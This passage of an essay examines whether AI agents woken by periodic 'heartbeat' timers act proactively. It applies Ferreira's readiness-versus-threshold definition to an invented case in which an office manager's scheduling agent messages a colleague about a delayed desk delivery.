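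Some software already provides such chances. The documentation of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, describes a "heartbeat" that by default gives the agent a turn every 30 minutes, or every hour with some accounts, so that it can bring up anything that needs attention. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature that can wake an idle agent as often as once a minute without a new message.

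### Acting without a command

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers a definition of proactive behaviour for systems like these. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It starts from what Ferreira calls the activation problem, which is how an agent should decide whether to do anything now, and if so, whether to act, ask, wait or hold back. A behaviour that is available to the agent is proactive if

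it is not commanded, and λ > ϑ

λ is readiness, a measure of how strongly one of the agent's standing commitments calls for attention at that moment. It depends on what the agent has observed, its own condition and what its rules permit. ϑ is the threshold that readiness has to pass. It rises when a mistake would be costly, when the agent is uncertain or when an interruption would be unwelcome, and it falls in an emergency. Passing the threshold only means that the situation calls for a decision, and the agent may still decide to wait.

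A command must come from someone with authority over the agent and tell the agent to do something now. The words "send the money today" on a web page don't come from someone with that authority, so Ferreira treats them as evidence about the situation. A rule that the user set last month permits the agent to act, but it isn't a command either.

Ferreira calls a thermostat's behaviour triggered rather than proactive, because its threshold never changes with the circumstances and it weighs nothing before it responds. The definition doesn't require an agent to be proactive, so a system that acts only when prompted can qualify if it has at least some perception, intent, appraisal of what matters, constraint and feedback.

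### A message nobody asked for

Suppose Priya, an office manager, has an agent that runs on a timer every half hour. Its standing instruction is to keep her projects on schedule. It reads her email and calendar and usually does nothing more. Her colleague Tom has booked workers to assemble new desks on Wednesday. On Tuesday afternoon, the agent writes to Tom and suggests moving the booking. The numbers below are invented, since Ferreira leaves the method of calculating them to engineers.

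| Time | What has changed | Readiness | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.6 | No message |
| 2.30 | The supplier says the desks may be late | 0.7 | 0.8 | No message |
| 3.00 | The supplier confirms they will come on Thursday | 0.9 | 0.6 | The agent writes to Tom |

At 2.30 the possible delay makes the commitment more pressing, but uncertainty raises the threshold. The confirmation, which arrives at 2.50, removes the uncertainty.

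On the inner-production reading, the model's calculation and the software that sent the result together triggered the message. If the agent is the whole program, both are inside it, so the message counts as internally initiated. If the agent is only the model, it produced the words, but software outside it sent them.

Whether the message was stimulus-independent depends on what triggered it at that moment, and the obvious candidate is the timer. If the timer is outside the agent, the message was externally triggered. Even if we count the timer as part of the agent, as we count a person's body clock as part of her, the supplier's email was still an outside event, and without it the 3.00 check would have ended like the others. Someone might reply that the email was only a background condition and the timer was the trigger. In that case, whether the message was spontaneous again depends on whether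 the timer is part of the agent.

On the agent-as-source reading, the timer matters much less. It determined when the agent looked, but it had gone off many times before without leading to a message. The email alone doesn't explain the message either, because an agent that only filed receipts would have left it unanswered. The message resulted from this agent's commitment to the schedule combined with the news in the email, which gives the agent some claim to be the message's source. Barandiaran and Almendros would object that the commitment came from Priya.

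To test whether the message was directed at keeping the project on schedule, we could change the facts beforehand and still let the timer go off at 3.00. If Tom had already moved the booking to Friday and the agent then didn't write to him, that would be good evidence that it wrote the original message to prevent a wasted visit. If it wrote to him anyway, it may just send a message whenever a supplier mentions a delay.

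In Ferreira's terms, the agent made no decision when it stayed silent at 1.30 and 2.30, because its readiness was below the threshold. If it had passed the threshold and chosen to wait until Tom was out of a meeting, its silence would have been deliberate. Priya couldn't tell which had happened without a record of the agent's calculations.

It is less clear whether the message was uncommanded. Ferreira says that behaviour is still proactive when it results from a regular tick that only triggers the agent's appraisal. But in Nous Research's software, a user sets up the heartbeat with a prompt as well as an interval. If Priya's prompt is "check whether anything has changed", nobody has told the agent to write to Tom. If it is "deal with anything that needs attention", the message looks like obedience to an open-ended command, and Ferreira counts "handle this" as a command. The prompt is hard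 to treat as a standing rule, even though Priya wrote it weeks ago, because the software delivers it again every half hour, each time as a request to do something now. Under the definition, the same message could therefore be proactive with one wording and commanded with the other, even if the agent wrote it for the same purpose and would have held it back in the same circumstances.
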